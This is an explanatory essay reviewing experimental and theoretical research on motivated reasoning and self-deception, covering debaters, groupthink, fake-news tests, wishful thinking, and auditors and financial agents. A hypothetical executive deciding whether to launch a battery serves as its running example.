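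Before the tournament, the two sides had given the same answers to factual questions. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters assigned to support a motion rated facts that favoured it as 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also 5.9 points more confident that their side would win in other debates. Each gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation. The two sides did not clearly differ in their donations. Averaged over the three measures, the effect was about a fifth as large as in earlier laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that journals may have favoured striking laboratory results, and that laboratory researchers may have picked topics on which people persuade themselves easily.

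After an hour of hearing the other side, debaters could list more opposing arguments, but the factual gap was still 5.1 points and the confidence gap was 7.9. Most of the factual gap remained the next day. The factual gap was about 10 points among less experienced debaters and 4 among more experienced ones, but experience made no difference to the confidence gap. The judges, who were mostly experienced debaters themselves, predicted the effect fairly well, so knowing about self-persuasion evidently does not prevent it.

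The researchers also used the tournaments to test whether people distort their beliefs less when mistakes cost more. When they raised the prize for an accurate answer from €5 to €50, the factual gap did not shrink. The gap in confidence fell by about 4 points, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. Earlier studies had also given mixed results. This is weak support for the economists' view, although the test was mild. Even with the larger prize, biased answers cost a debater only about €2 in expected winnings, far less than an executive might lose.

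It is also uncertain whether the debaters wanted to believe their side. On average, they came up with almost one more argument for it than against it. Like the students who argued for higher tuition fees, they may have failed to allow for having looked mostly for arguments on one side. One-sided arguments accounted for 14 per cent of the effect on their beliefs about facts and 44 per cent of the effect on their confidence. Debaters might want to believe their side if belief helped them win, but those whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side scored only slightly better, and the difference may be due to chance. The Munich experiment is better evidence of a motive because its participants had no case to prepare.

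These experiments suggest that arguing the firm's case every day has a real but modest effect on a leader's beliefs. The 7-point gap is between two opposing sides, so a typical debater moved by perhaps 4 points. If Ward's honest estimate of the risk were 43 per cent, a shift of that size would lower it to 39, and she would still delay the launch because her rule is to stop at one third. The shift would change her decision only if her honest estimate were only slightly above one third.

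Leaders, however, argue the same side for years, while debaters switch from round to round. During the debates, left-leaning and right-leaning debaters moved closer to agreement, but debaters assigned to opposite sides did not. Schwardmann and colleagues think this may be because debaters had to keep defending their assigned side. Executives have to keep defending their firms, so the effect could build up, but no experiment has lasted long enough to show whether it does. The researchers speculate that self-persuasion contributed to the rise and fall of companies like Theranos, the blood-testing start-up. Unlike debaters, founders also choose what to argue for, and many presumably believed in their product before they had to sell it.

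### How denial spreads among colleagues

Ward's engineers also have to decide what to make of the test report. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, models a group working on a joint project whose members all receive the same bad news about it. Each member can accept the news and stop, or put it out of mind and carry on. Accepting it leads to a better decision but means living with the prospect of failure until the outcome arrives. How bad that prospect is depends on what the other members do.

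Denial spreads when other people's denial does harm, a result that Bénabou calls the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle. If the battery's cells are flawed, colleagues who ignore the problem and keep shipping will make the recall and the lawsuits worse. The more of them do so, the more frightening the truth becomes and the more tempting it is to look away. If the bad news is instead that demand will be weak, colleagues who ignore it and keep selling still bring in some money. That makes the news easier for a realistic engineer to accept, so denial limits itself.

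A group can get stuck in either state if

(1 − q)(H − L) < (1 − a)(−L)

Here *q* is the probability of good news, *H* is the value of carrying on if the news is good, and *L* is its value if the news is bad. A share *a* of each person's result depends on their own work, and the rest depends on their colleagues. The left side of the inequality reflects the appeal of believing in the good outcome whatever colleagues do, and the right side is the harm that colleagues' denial causes. When the inequality holds, people whose sensitivity to hope and dread falls within a certain range will each face the news if the others do and ignore it if the others ignore it. Two firms with the same people and the same product could then respond to the same report in opposite ways.

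For example, suppose carrying on is worth 10 after good news and −10 after bad news, and the probability of bad news is 5 per cent. The left side is 0.05 × 20 = 1, and the right side is 10 times the share that depends on colleagues, so the condition holds when that share exceeds a tenth. If the probability of bad news were 40 per cent, the left side would be 8 and the share would have to exceed four fifths. Groups are therefore most at risk from rare disasters. Bénabou singles out new and complex technologies that are usually profitable but could occasionally be catastrophic, and organizations whose members cannot easily leave or sell their stake.

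In the model, beliefs also spread from leaders to employees. Ward's choices affect her engineers' jobs much more than any one engineer's choices affect hers, so whether they accept bad news depends mostly on whether she does. Her optimism helped her start the company and may have been useful when the worst outcome was a failed product, but it may become dangerous once the company sells to thousands of households. Bénabou also finds that a firm can benefit from protecting dissenters in advance, because everyone may prefer to silence them once the bad news arrives.

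Some real cases look like this. Employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, had on average 58 per cent of their pension portfolios in its shares, although they could have sold at almost any time. Employees of the investment bank Bear Stearns held 30 per cent of its stock until the end. They probably believed in their firms, since cynics would have sold. But honest optimists would also have kept their shares, and so might people who had never thought about diversifying. When Bénabou wrote, the evidence for denial in whole firms came from case studies and official inquiries, and nobody had tested it formally. The model also leaves out other reasons for staff to agree with their leader, such as learning from her or having joined because they shared her views.

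### Motivated reasoning without an audience

*Why Motivated Reasoning?*, an online essay, disputes the idea that people reason this way because it helps them negotiate with others. Someone playing a computer game at ten in the evening has nobody to persuade when they decide that this turn is not a natural stopping point and that half an hour less sleep won't matter. When there is an audience, self-deception can make things worse, as when a person insists they did nothing wrong although an apology would plainly be better received. The essay proposes that a short-sighted part of the mind, which seeks immediate pleasure, tricks a newer part that plans ahead. On this view, motivated reasoning is a side effect of how the mind developed and was never useful in itself.

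This is a good objection to Trivers's theory if that theory is supposed to explain every case. It is a much weaker objection to Bénabou and Tirole, who treat persuasion as only one of several benefits. The player enjoys another hour of the game without guilt, and the person who will not apologize keeps a good opinion of themselves. Bénabou and Tirole also accept that self-deception can leave people worse off overall. One reader of the essay pointed out that gamblers overestimate their chances even though this brings them no immediate reward, unless the belief is itself a reward, which is what the economists mean by comfort. Ward could therefore fool herself while reading the report alone at home that evening, before she has to convince anyone.

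But if comfort, pride, motivation and persuasion all count as benefits, one can find a benefit behind almost any belief after the fact. The evidence for the theory is stronger where researchers assigned the benefit at random, as they did in Munich and in laboratory tests with assigned payoffs.

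## The sceptics' view: convenient beliefs can arise without bias from desire

Helen Ward might have blamed the fan even if she had stood to gain nothing from a launch. Sceptics about motivated reasoning think that such cases are common and that most of the evidence for the bias cannot rule them out.

Dale Miller and Michael Ross argued in 1975 that vanity need not explain why people take credit for their successes and blame circumstances for their failures. People usually expect to succeed and work towards it, so a success looks like the result of what they did, while a failure seems to need some other explanation. Ward expected her battery to pass, so when it failed, it was natural to look for a fault in the test chamber, whatever she stood to earn.

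### Two readers and two studies

In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave the same two studies to students who supported the death penalty and students who opposed it. One study found that the penalty deters murder, and the other found that it does not. Each side thought the study that agreed with it was better research, and after reading both, each said it had become more convinced of its original view. Hutmacher and colleagues list this among the earliest demonstrations that people rate evidence more favourably when it suits them. But the students differed in what they believed as well as in what they wanted, and a calculation with invented numbers shows how much belief alone can explain.

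Suppose that a supporter is 80 per cent sure that the penalty deters murder, and an opponent is only 20 per cent sure. Both think that half of all such studies are sound. A sound study gets the right answer nine times in ten, and a flawed one is no better than a coin toss. The supporter therefore expects a sound study to find deterrence with probability

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

and a flawed one to find it with probability 0.5. When a study does find deterrence, the supporter's estimate of the chance that it is sound rises from 50 per cent to 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.5), or 60 per cent. When a study finds no deterrence, the estimate falls to 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.5), or 34 per cent. The opponent's figures are the other way round. Each reader thinks much better of the study that agrees with them, although neither has made a mistake and neither cares about the answer.

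This does not yet explain why the two sides moved apart. In the example the studies cancel out, so readers who update correctly stay where they began, at 80 and 20 per cent. They would move apart if they made an error unrelated to desire. They might mark a study down because it contradicts their opinion, then give it less weight when they revise that opinion. A supporter who does this uses the opinion twice and ends at about 87 per cent.

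Differences in trust can have the same effect without any error. Perhaps the supporter has learned to regard researchers who report no deterrence as campaigners, who would report none 60 per cent of the time if the penalty worked and 80 per cent of the time if it did not. Their study then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.8, or 3/4, and is only weak evidence against deterrence. The supporter trusts the researchers who reported deterrence more, and gives their study a likelihood ratio of 3. The supporter's odds on deterrence rise from 4:1 to 9:1 (4 × 3 × 3/4 = 9), or from 80 to 90 per cent. An opponent with the opposite suspicions goes from 20 per cent to 10. Both have followed Bayes' theorem exactly, yet they disagree more after seeing the same two studies.

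In *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, Druckman and McGrath (2018) describe an observational equivalence problem, in which a person protecting an opinion and a person who wants the truth but trusts different sources can behave in the same way. In one experiment they discuss, a message about the scientific consensus on climate change shifted the views of most groups but not those of well-informed Republicans. Those Republicans may have been defending their view, or they may have had little confidence in climate scientists. Even people who move away from a message's position may be reasoning well, because it can be sensible to do the opposite of what a knowledgeable speaker advises if that speaker's goals are opposed to yours.

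Druckman and McGrath think there is little clear evidence on whether motivated reasoning is common or rare. They also think that anyone hoping to change a person's mind should care whether that person distrusts the evidence or is resisting its conclusion. If Ward distrusts the test chamber, a clean repeat in another laboratory should settle the question for her, but if she is protecting the launch, she may find something wrong with that laboratory too.

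They also set a stricter standard than the first calculation above. They define a person aiming for accuracy as one who judges evidence independently of the belief it bears on, though trust in its source may vary. Some of the researchers whom Hutmacher and colleagues review go further and say that a study's merits should not depend on its result. A surprising result is a fair reason to suspect a hidden flaw, but it doesn't change the sample size. In the caffeine experiment, readers who felt threatened by a study rated even its sample size as less adequate, which is harder to explain as honest doubt.

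Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand extended the objection in 2020 to experiments that had seemed to escape it. In a common design, researchers describe the same methods to everyone but randomly vary the result. Changing the result changes how believable the study is to a reader as well as how welcome it is. The same problem arises when researchers vary which party endorses a policy, since people trust the parties differently. They concluded that these designs often fail to show that motives affect reasoning, but did not claim that motives have no effect.

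The underlying difficulty is arithmetical. One can treat a wish as a third number that multiplies the odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio × effect of the wish

A wish that multiplied Ward's odds of a flaw by 4/9 would bring her to 25 per cent, and so would more optimistic starting odds. Qiao (2026) notes in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* that a wish leads to the same final belief whether it distorts the starting odds or the reading of the evidence. Someone who sees only Ward's conclusion therefore can't tell how much of it came from her starting odds, the evidence or a wish.

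A partial remedy is to ask people about their beliefs and their wishes separately. Celniker and Ditto did this in a 2024 experiment that Hutmacher and colleagues describe. Participants said whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, then judged the methods of a fictitious study. Some knew the study's findings and others did not. Beliefs and wishes both contributed to the bias. But people may say that a policy works because they support it, or support it because they think it works, so separate questions do not fully separate the causes.

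### Messages that carry no information

Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, found a way to fix the likelihood ratio in advance. His rule is the same as the one above, except that it uses logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

log-odds after a message = log-odds before + log(likelihood ratio) + φ × (difference in attractiveness)

The last term compares how attractive it would be for the message to be true with how attractive it would be for it to be false. The number φ (phi) is the person's susceptibility to such wishes, and someone whose φ is zero follows Bayes' theorem. If a message has a likelihood ratio of 1, the logarithm is zero and the middle term disappears. Any difference in how people react to welcome and unwelcome messages of this kind must then come from the last term. For example, if the last term is 0.2 for a welcome message and −0.2 for an unwelcome one,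 a person who starts at 50 per cent moves to 55 per cent after the welcome message or 45 per cent after the unwelcome one.

Thaler built such messages from people's own guesses. In 2018, he asked Americans online factual questions about political topics. For example, he told them that the US murder rate was 54 per million in the year before Barack Obama took office, and asked what it was at the end of his presidency. Participants answered with the number that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then read a message that the answer was either higher or lower than their guess. The message came either from "True News", which was always right, or from "Fake News", which was always wrong. Participants estimated the chance that it came from True News and earned more for accurate estimates.

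A participant who guesses 50 is saying that the true answer is equally likely to be higher or lower than 50. From her point of view, True News and Fake News are equally likely to tell her "higher", so the message gives her no clue about which of them sent it. Her earlier opinions about crime should make no difference, because her guess already takes them into account.

The analysis covered 897 people who preferred one party to the other. They thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that did not. The gap appeared on eight of the nine political topics and was larger among stronger partisans. Their ratings of messages about neutral subjects, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, were in between. Participants were also more willing to believe that they had outscored other people. A year later, Thaler repeated the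 experiment with new participants and confirmed the main results.

If wishes had already pushed people's guesses too far in one direction, a false message would push them further that way, and they would like it better than a true one. Participants did trust Fake News more than True News on political questions, by 6 points, but not on neutral ones.

The method depends on people reporting their true midpoint. A Republican who privately expects a murder rate of 60 but writes 50 has a good reason to believe "higher". Thaler checked for several versions of this problem. People whose stated range was symmetrical around their guess showed the same bias, and scores gave no sign that people were guessing strategically. Participants also moved further in their party's direction after their first guess, which they would have had no reason to do if they had merely been cheering for their party, because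 their first guess would already have reflected that. It is harder to exclude the possibility that people guess hastily and then move towards their real, more partisan opinion once they see a second screen. The experiment also cannot separate a strong wish from a high susceptibility, because only their product affects the answer.

These results weaken the sceptics' appeal to trust. Druckman and McGrath treat differences in trust as an explanation that doesn't involve motivated reasoning, but Thaler's participants trusted a source more because it told them something they wanted to hear. Andrew Little's model in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* explains how this could happen outside the laboratory. People's opinion of a politician depends partly on their opinion of the newspapers that report on him, so a wish to admire the politician can also distort their view of the newspapers. If Ward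 has come to distrust a supplier who keeps warning her about the cells, she may have judged the supplier fairly, or her distrust may already have been shaped by her wish for the warnings to be wrong.

### Whether good news is enough

People would presumably like to hear that more children survive leukaemia. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (Thaler, 2022) used the same kind of message to test whether liking the news is enough to bias people. More than 1,500 people answered questions on subjects such as childhood leukaemia, infant mortality and global poverty, then judged whether a message about the answer was true.

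They rated good news 0.2 percentage points *less* likely to be true than bad news, with a standard error of 0.7, so the experiment rules out all but a small effect. Unusual fair-mindedness does not explain this result, because participants in the same research favoured messages that suited their party by 5.3 points and messages that flattered their own performance by 8.5. Optimists and pessimists were not cancelling each other out either, since people whose first guesses were optimistic treated good news much like everyone else did.

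This is a problem for theories in which people believe things because they are pleasant. In a separate survey, most respondents expected the good news to make people happier but not to bias them. Thaler concludes that to bias beliefs, a wish must also involve something like a person's self-image, identity, own welfare or need to persuade. Ward's hope that no family suffers a fire may therefore barely distort her reading of the report. Her wish to be someone who designs safe batteries could distort it more, and so could her bonus. The leukaemia questions provide little evidence about the bonus, though, because the participants had nothing to gain from the answers.

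### Payoffs that chance decides

Experimenters can randomly assign people a stake in the answer, so that the stake is unrelated to their prior beliefs. Even then, a difference in beliefs may not come from desire. In a series of experiments on legal bargaining, participants playing the plaintiff predicted a larger court award than those playing the defendant. Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, points out that each side may have concentrated on the arguments in its favour and remembered them best, as the competitive debaters may have done.

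Mayraz ran an experiment with 145 Oxford students in which they had nothing to argue about. They looked at charts of what they thought were wheat prices and predicted the price on a later date. "Farmers" earned more if the price turned out to be high, "Bakers" earned more if it was low, and both could earn a bonus for accuracy. The Farmers predicted higher prices than the Bakers did. Cautious Farmers should have predicted lower prices, because they would then have earned the bonus when the price was low and their other earnings were small.

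Raising the largest possible bonus from £1 to £5 did not reduce the difference between Farmers and Bakers. Under Brunnermeier and Parker's model of optimism, the difference should have shrunk to a fifth of its size. Mayraz therefore favoured a theory in which people do not weigh the losses that wishful thinking may cause, so a serious bias could persist in high-stakes decisions.

Other researchers have struggled to find the same effect. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports that a later team failed to replicate Mayraz's result and instead found people somewhat pessimistic. Kai Barron (2021) gave participants information of known reliability about prizes they might win. On average, they updated their beliefs roughly as Bayes' theorem requires, with no significant difference between good and bad news.

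Engelmann and colleagues suspected that these experiments had used the wrong kind of stake, because nearly all of them involved money that participants might gain. In their five experiments, 1,714 people said which of two patterns they saw on a screen. One pattern meant that a mild electric shock, or in later experiments a loss of money, might follow within eight seconds. Their answers had no effect on what happened to them, yet participants identified the threatening pattern less accurately than the other one. The researchers regularly switched which pattern carried the threat, so a general tendency to see one pattern could not explain the result.

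In the fifth experiment, with 600 people, the researchers described the money as either a loss or a gain. Participants showed wishful thinking only when it was described as a loss. Fear seems to be a stronger motive than hope, at least over a few seconds. If that is true of executives, a threat to the company's survival may affect their judgement more than the prospect of growth does. But larger losses made participants more anxious without clearly making them more biased.

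They also raised the reward for accuracy, in some cases by a factor of 200. In the first three experiments this made people concentrate harder but did not reduce their bias. It helped only in the fourth, where they could look at the pattern for longer and so get better evidence. The economists' view may therefore hold only when people can get better evidence. Ward might respond to a larger penalty for error if she can repeat the test, but perhaps not if she can only reread the same ambiguous report.

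### One explanation or several

Ward has two explanations for the heat, a broken fan and flawed cells. She could give each some weight, or settle on the one that best fits the evidence and ignore the other. Qiao tested which approach is more open to wishful thinking.

The experiment used two carts, each holding an urn X and an urn Y. A computer secretly picked one cart and one urn and drew a ball, and 193 students at Purdue University estimated the chance that the ball had come from an urn X. In one problem, 70 per cent of the balls in X and 25 per cent of those in Y were purple in the first cart, compared with 35 and 85 per cent in the second. If a purple ball comes from the first cart, the chance of X is 74 per cent, and if it comes from the second, 29 per cent. Purple balls are more common in the second cart, so someone who adopts the better-fitting explanation assumes the ball came from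 there and answers 29 per cent. Bayes' theorem requires averaging across both carts, which gives 49 per cent.

Now suppose that both people want the urn to be X, and that the wish multiplies the odds of X by slightly more than 1.7. The averager's estimate rises from 49 per cent to 62. An equally strong wish moves the other person's estimate much further, from 29 per cent to 83, because it also makes the first cart seem to fit better than the second. The second person could still say, sincerely, that they had chosen the explanation that fitted best.

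Each student did two blocks of problems in random order. In one block both urns paid the same, and Qiao used those answers to sort the students into types. In the other, one urn, X, paid an extra 20 tokens, worth about 13 cents. This raised the average estimate for X by 1.7 percentage points. The increase was 8.4 points among the 33 students who tended to adopt the best-fitting explanation, and 0.5 points among the 132 who averaged, which could easily be chance. The remaining 28 mostly ignored the ball.

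So about a sixth of the students produced most of the overall effect. The result depends somewhat on how one sorts them. When Qiao allowed some types to be more careless than others, 63 people counted as adopting a single explanation and their shift fell to 4.9 points, though it was still significantly larger than that of the averagers. Qiao asked only for estimates, not which cart people had in mind, so the idea that they switched from one explanation to the other remains partly a conjecture. It does fit the problem with the purple balls, where seven students closely followed the best-fitting explanation when both urns paid the same. When X paid more, six of them gave answers near those of the more welcome explanation.

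### Whether ambiguity gives desire more room

Kunda argued that people can believe only what they can justify. If so, a wish should have more effect when the evidence is unclear, and two of the payoff experiments support this. In one, the gap between Farmers and Bakers was wider on the charts that participants felt less sure about. In the other, Engelmann and colleagues made their patterns harder to read in three visual tasks, and wishful thinking grew each time. A recent working paper on political news, *Sorting Fact from Fiction* (2026), also reports more motivated reasoning on complex topics than on simple ones. On some topics, people with higher cognitive ability were more biased. This complicates Pennycook and Rand's 2019 argument that people believe false headlines mainly because they do not stop to think.

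Qiao also looked for the effect by testing whether it takes a stronger wish to change someone's preferred explanation when one explanation fits much better than when the two fit almost equally well. The estimates pointed in this direction but were not statistically significant. With only 33 people in the relevant group and seven suitable problems, the test could have missed a real effect.

Hu and Papadokonstantaki (2025) found the opposite. They gave people feedback that bore on their self-image and varied how much those people knew about its accuracy. According to Qiao, people favoured good news most when they knew exactly how accurate the feedback was, and not at all when its accuracy was ambiguous.

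These findings may be compatible, because "ambiguous" covers two situations. Engelmann's participants could not tell what they were looking at, so they could see what they hoped to see. Hu and Papadokonstantaki's participants knew what the feedback said but not how far to rely on it, and people may respond to that kind of doubt by discounting everything, including good news. Consistent with this, participants in an experiment by Yucheng Liang (2025) gave less weight to reports from sources of uncertain accuracy, especially when the news was good. This explanation is a guess, because nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of ambiguity in a single experiment. If it is right, Ward would be more prone to wishful thinking about her four hot units and broken fan than about a clear verdict from a laboratory she knew nothing about.

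### What the effects imply for one leader

Ward's honest estimate of the risk was 43 per cent, and her rule is to delay if it exceeds one third. The table shifts her estimate by the amounts that Thaler and Qiao found. Thaler's 9 points are the gap between welcome and unwelcome messages, so a wish in one direction accounts for about half of that.

The last column shows the result for a large group of leaders who follow Ward's rule and whose honest estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. A third of them would launch without any bias. If a wish lowers every estimate by 8.4 points, another 8.4 leaders in every 100 will launch, so the wish will account for 8.4 of every 41.7 launches.

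| Shift caused by the wish | Ward's estimate of the risk | Share of all launches caused by the wish |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 points (everyone in the urn experiment) | 41% | 5% |
| 4.5 points (half the gap between political messages) | 38% | 12% |
| 8.4 points (people who adopt one explanation) | 34% | 20% |

Ward delays the launch in every row. Her wish would have to be considerably stronger than the average one in these experiments to bring her down to 25 per cent. Even in the bottom row, four out of five leaders who launch would have done so anyway. A decision to launch is also weak evidence about the leader who makes it, because it is 41.7 per cent likely if wishes have this effect and 33.3 per cent likely if they have none, a likelihood ratio of 1.25.

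However, an average can hide differences between individuals. A mean shift of 8.4 points could come from everyone moving a little, or from one person in five moving 42 points while the rest don't move. Under Qiao's theory, the second pattern is more likely among people who commit to a single explanation. A leader who does this may be unaffected on one question and badly wrong on the next.

The stakes were also tiny. Qiao's students stood to gain 13 cents from an urn, while Ward stands to gain a bonus and her company's first profit. There is only weak evidence that her bias would be proportionally larger. When Mayraz halved participants' stake in the price, the bias also fell by about half, but he had too little data to rule out no change. Larger losses made no clear difference in the pattern experiments.

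It also matters whether a wish acts once or again with every new piece of evidence. In Mayraz's theory it works like a change in a person's starting odds, so enough good evidence will overwhelm it. In Thaler's rule it biases how the person reads each message. His political gap corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 1.2 in the welcome direction each time. If Ward received five more uninformative reports and read each with that much bias, her estimate of the risk would fall from 43 per cent to 23, and she would launch. The experiments cannot show which theory is right about a leader who spends years on one question, because their participants moved on to a new problem after each judgement.

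## Evidence from auditors, bankers and managers

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students or online volunteers. Auditors, bankers and managers deal with the same kinds of question for years and can lose a lot by getting them wrong. But they also have more reason to say things they do not believe. An engineer who tells Helen Ward that the fan was at fault may believe it, or he may say it because he is worried about his job. Researchers therefore need to find out whether professionals believe what they say before asking why they believe it.

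### What advisers believe in private

An auditor checks whether a company's accounts follow the accounting rules. Investors rely on the result, but the company chooses and pays the auditor. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, asked 139 auditors from one of the largest US accounting firms to judge five difficult cases. In one, a sporting-goods chain sold memberships that lasted one year, three years or a lifetime, and counted the whole fee as income in the year the customer paid. The researchers told half the auditors that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor.

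Auditors in the role of working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those in the role of working for an investor. If the role made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about four times in a hundred (p = .037). The auditors also gave their own estimates of the right figures. Those working for the company were slightly more generous, but Moore and colleagues report that this difference was not statistically significant (p = .081). However, the test statistic they give implies a p-value of .046, so the result is best treated as borderline.

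If the auditors working for investors judged the accounts fairly, the role explains 8 of every 29 approvals, or more than a quarter, but they may have been too strict. All the auditors had reason to watch for bias. They had recently left Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and they had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". Their age and experience made no difference to their answers. But the cases were hypothetical and nobody paid them to be accurate, so some may have given the answer they thought a company's auditor would give.

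In two further experiments, the researchers paid people to say what they really thought. Each experiment had 112 participants, who worked in groups of four as a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. They all read the same report about E-Settle, a company that settled disputes online. The buyer and seller publicly said what they thought the company was worth, their agents gave public advice, and the buyer and seller then negotiated a price. The researchers also asked each agent for a private estimate that was as impartial as possible. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and agents earned an extra $3 if their private estimate was within $3 million of that figure.

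One experiment varied how the agents were paid, and the other varied how well they knew their clients.

| Agents | Average private estimate | Distance from the professors' value | How far they thought their role had moved them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers' agents, pay experiment | $17.6m | +$3.6m | +$0.9m |
| Buyers' agents, pay experiment | $9.8m | −$4.2m | −$0.1m |
| Sellers' agents, relationship experiment | $16.5m | +$2.5m | +$1.1m |
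| Buyers' agents, relationship experiment | $11.3m | −$2.7m | −$0.6m |

The two sides' private estimates were therefore $7.8 million apart in one experiment and $5.2 million apart in the other. (Moore and colleagues put the sellers' agents in the pay experiment $2.9 million above the professors, but the averages they report imply $3.6 million.)

The agents had also stated publicly the most a buyer should consider paying and the least a seller should consider accepting. The midpoints of those two prices were $7.1 million apart in the pay experiment and $7.4 million apart in the relationship experiment. The private gap was no smaller than the public one in the pay experiment, and about 30 per cent smaller in the relationship experiment. The agents seem to have believed most of what they said on their clients' behalf.

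Money did not explain the bias, since even agents paid a flat $9, who gained nothing by favouring their client, were biased. Other agents shared in their client's result or hoped that the client would reward them afterwards, but the type of pay had no significant effect on agents' private estimates. The experiment had only 56 agents, however, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay.

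Friendship made no clear difference either. Agents who chatted with their clients about their home towns and hobbies were not significantly more biased than the rest. Agents who never met their clients were biased by $1.4 million in the client's favour, compared with $3.5 million for the other agents, but that difference could be due to chance (p = .11).

The agents may not have been entirely candid in their private estimates. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that some may have wanted to be consistent with their public advice, and $3 was a weak incentive to contradict it. If the estimates were sincere, they need not have come from wanting a particular answer. The agents had spent the session thinking about one side's case and had seen their client's valuation before giving their own. This one-sided work may have been enough to bias their estimates, as with competitive debaters who persuade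 themselves of the side they argue.

The agents knew they were biased, but not by how much. They rated the influence of their role at an average of 4.6 on a 0-to-10 scale. Yet the bias they admitted to in dollars would account for only 13 per cent of the gap between the two sides in the pay experiment and 34 per cent in the relationship experiment. The answer scale stopped at $3 million, which may have lowered a few of the dollar answers. Agents could also bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors' value. In the relationship experiment, 57 per cent took the bet, but only 25 per cent were close enough to win.

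If executives are like these agents, telling them to correct for their bias will not help much, because they may sincerely try and still remove only the part they can recognize.

### Moral seduction

Even a slight bias may do harm if it carries over from one judgement to the next. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that one compromise often leads to another. In their theory of "moral seduction", pressure on professionals builds up so gradually that most do not notice how far their judgement has shifted.

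They describe an auditor who, in the first year, lets a client keep an accounting practice that barely complies with the rules. The next year the client slightly breaks the rules, and the auditor overlooks it because objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation to avoid admitting two mistakes, and hopes the client will fix the problem before the next audit. By the fourth year, the auditor and client are working together to hide what they have done.

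This auditor starts with a defensible judgement, probably believes his own excuses for a while, and ends up lying. An investigator who discovered the cover-up might wrongly conclude that the auditor had been dishonest from the start.

A small bias can also build up by changing the standard a person applies. Suppose Ward raises her one-third limit by 4 percentage points, about as much as preparing a case moved the debaters, and then treats the risk she accepted as her new limit. After she does this three times, her limit is 45 per cent. She would then launch the present battery even if she read the test report correctly and put the risk at 43 per cent.

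Auditors face steady pressure to please the companies they audit. Companies are more likely to replace their auditor after a critical report, and many auditors go on to work for their clients. By 1999, the major accounting firms earned 66 per cent of their revenue from consulting and other non-audit services. The threat of a lawsuit pushes the other way, but lawsuits are uncertain and come much later than a client's displeasure.

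Moore, Tetlock and colleagues add that making people justify their decisions can worsen the bias if they know what their audience wants to hear. Requiring them to justify decisions works better when the audience is expert and its views are hard to guess. Arthur Andersen had an internal group to hold its auditors to high standards, but the firm's leaders overruled the group's advice about Enron.

In 2000, the US Securities and Exchange Commission held hearings on whether consulting work was compromising audits. The commissioners wanted an email or memo that would prove deliberate corruption, and the industry's representatives replied that there was no evidence of a single tainted audit. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues point out that auditors who are unaware of their bias will never write such a memo. Unbiased auditors won't write one either, so a clean record is evidence against deliberate deception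 but can't show whether a belief came from fair or motivated reasoning. The same will be true of AI leaders' private records.

The evidence for moral seduction is mixed. Several studies have found that audits get worse the longer an auditor works with a client, as the theory predicts, but researchers disagree about whether consulting fees bias auditors. The four-year story is hypothetical. Some auditors do commit deliberate fraud. US regulators found that Arthur Andersen had conspired to hide accounting data at Waste Management, which overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years.

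### When people know they are biased

An accountants' representative told the commission in 2000, "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being." This is a very clear example of the illusion of objectivity. The E-Settle agents were less confident of their fairness, and Cusimano and Lombrozo have studied people who admit to a bias and are content with it.

They first asked 347 people about claims such as "God exists" and "genetically modified foods are safe to eat". Participants said whether they believed each claim and how well their evidence supported it. They also said whether believing it would make them a better or more helpful person, and whether it would make their life easier or make others like them more.

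When people thought that their evidence did not favour a claim, they still believed it 17 per cent of the time overall, and 43 per cent of the time when the claim was among the fifth they considered most morally valuable. They generally felt justified in doing so. Practical benefits did not have this effect once the researchers controlled for moral value.

This is a problem for the plausibility constraint if a justification must be evidence. It is less of a problem if people also accept "believing this makes me a better person" as a justification, although that presumably would not persuade Kunda's dispassionate observer.

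In a later experiment, 700 people read about one of two real studies of restaurant tips. One had found that black customers tipped less than white customers, and the other had found no difference. Seventy per cent of those who read about the second study accepted its finding, but only 53 per cent of those who read about the first did. Participants' earlier guesses had leaned slightly towards a difference, so prior belief does not easily explain why fewer people accepted that finding.

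Those who rejected the unwelcome finding were more likely than those who accepted it to say a concern for respect had influenced them. They also thought it had influenced them as much as it influenced other people, so they did not show the usual blind spot. Most participants said they had given this concern the right weight, but they still thought other people were more prone to *wishful thinking*.

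People may encourage this kind of bias in each other. In an earlier paper, *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* (2021), Cusimano and Lombrozo reported that people demand less evidence for a morally beneficial belief than for a morally risky one, and sometimes think that others ought to hold beliefs the evidence does not support. In a company with a moral mission, colleagues might therefore praise a biased judgement they would criticize elsewhere.

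People's attitudes to bias also seem to affect how biased they are. *Believe What You Will*, a doctoral thesis by Jettinghoff (2025), found that many people approve of letting social, emotional and especially moral goals influence their factual beliefs. Those who approved of social and emotional influences showed a self-serving bias, while those who disapproved did not. Moral motives were harder to resist. Even people who said only evidence should count were more willing to treat an anecdote as evidence when it supported a moral conclusion they wanted.

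None of these studies involved executives or beliefs worth a lot of money. If the pattern holds for executives, Ward will be least aware of her bias when it serves her bonus and most aware when it serves a cause. If she thinks home batteries will save lives by replacing polluting generators, she might say openly, even proudly, that this is why she gives the cells the benefit of the doubt. Her answer would be honest but perhaps incomplete, since her favorable view of the cells also earns her the bonus. A leader who admits to a moral motive may also have a financial one that they do not notice.

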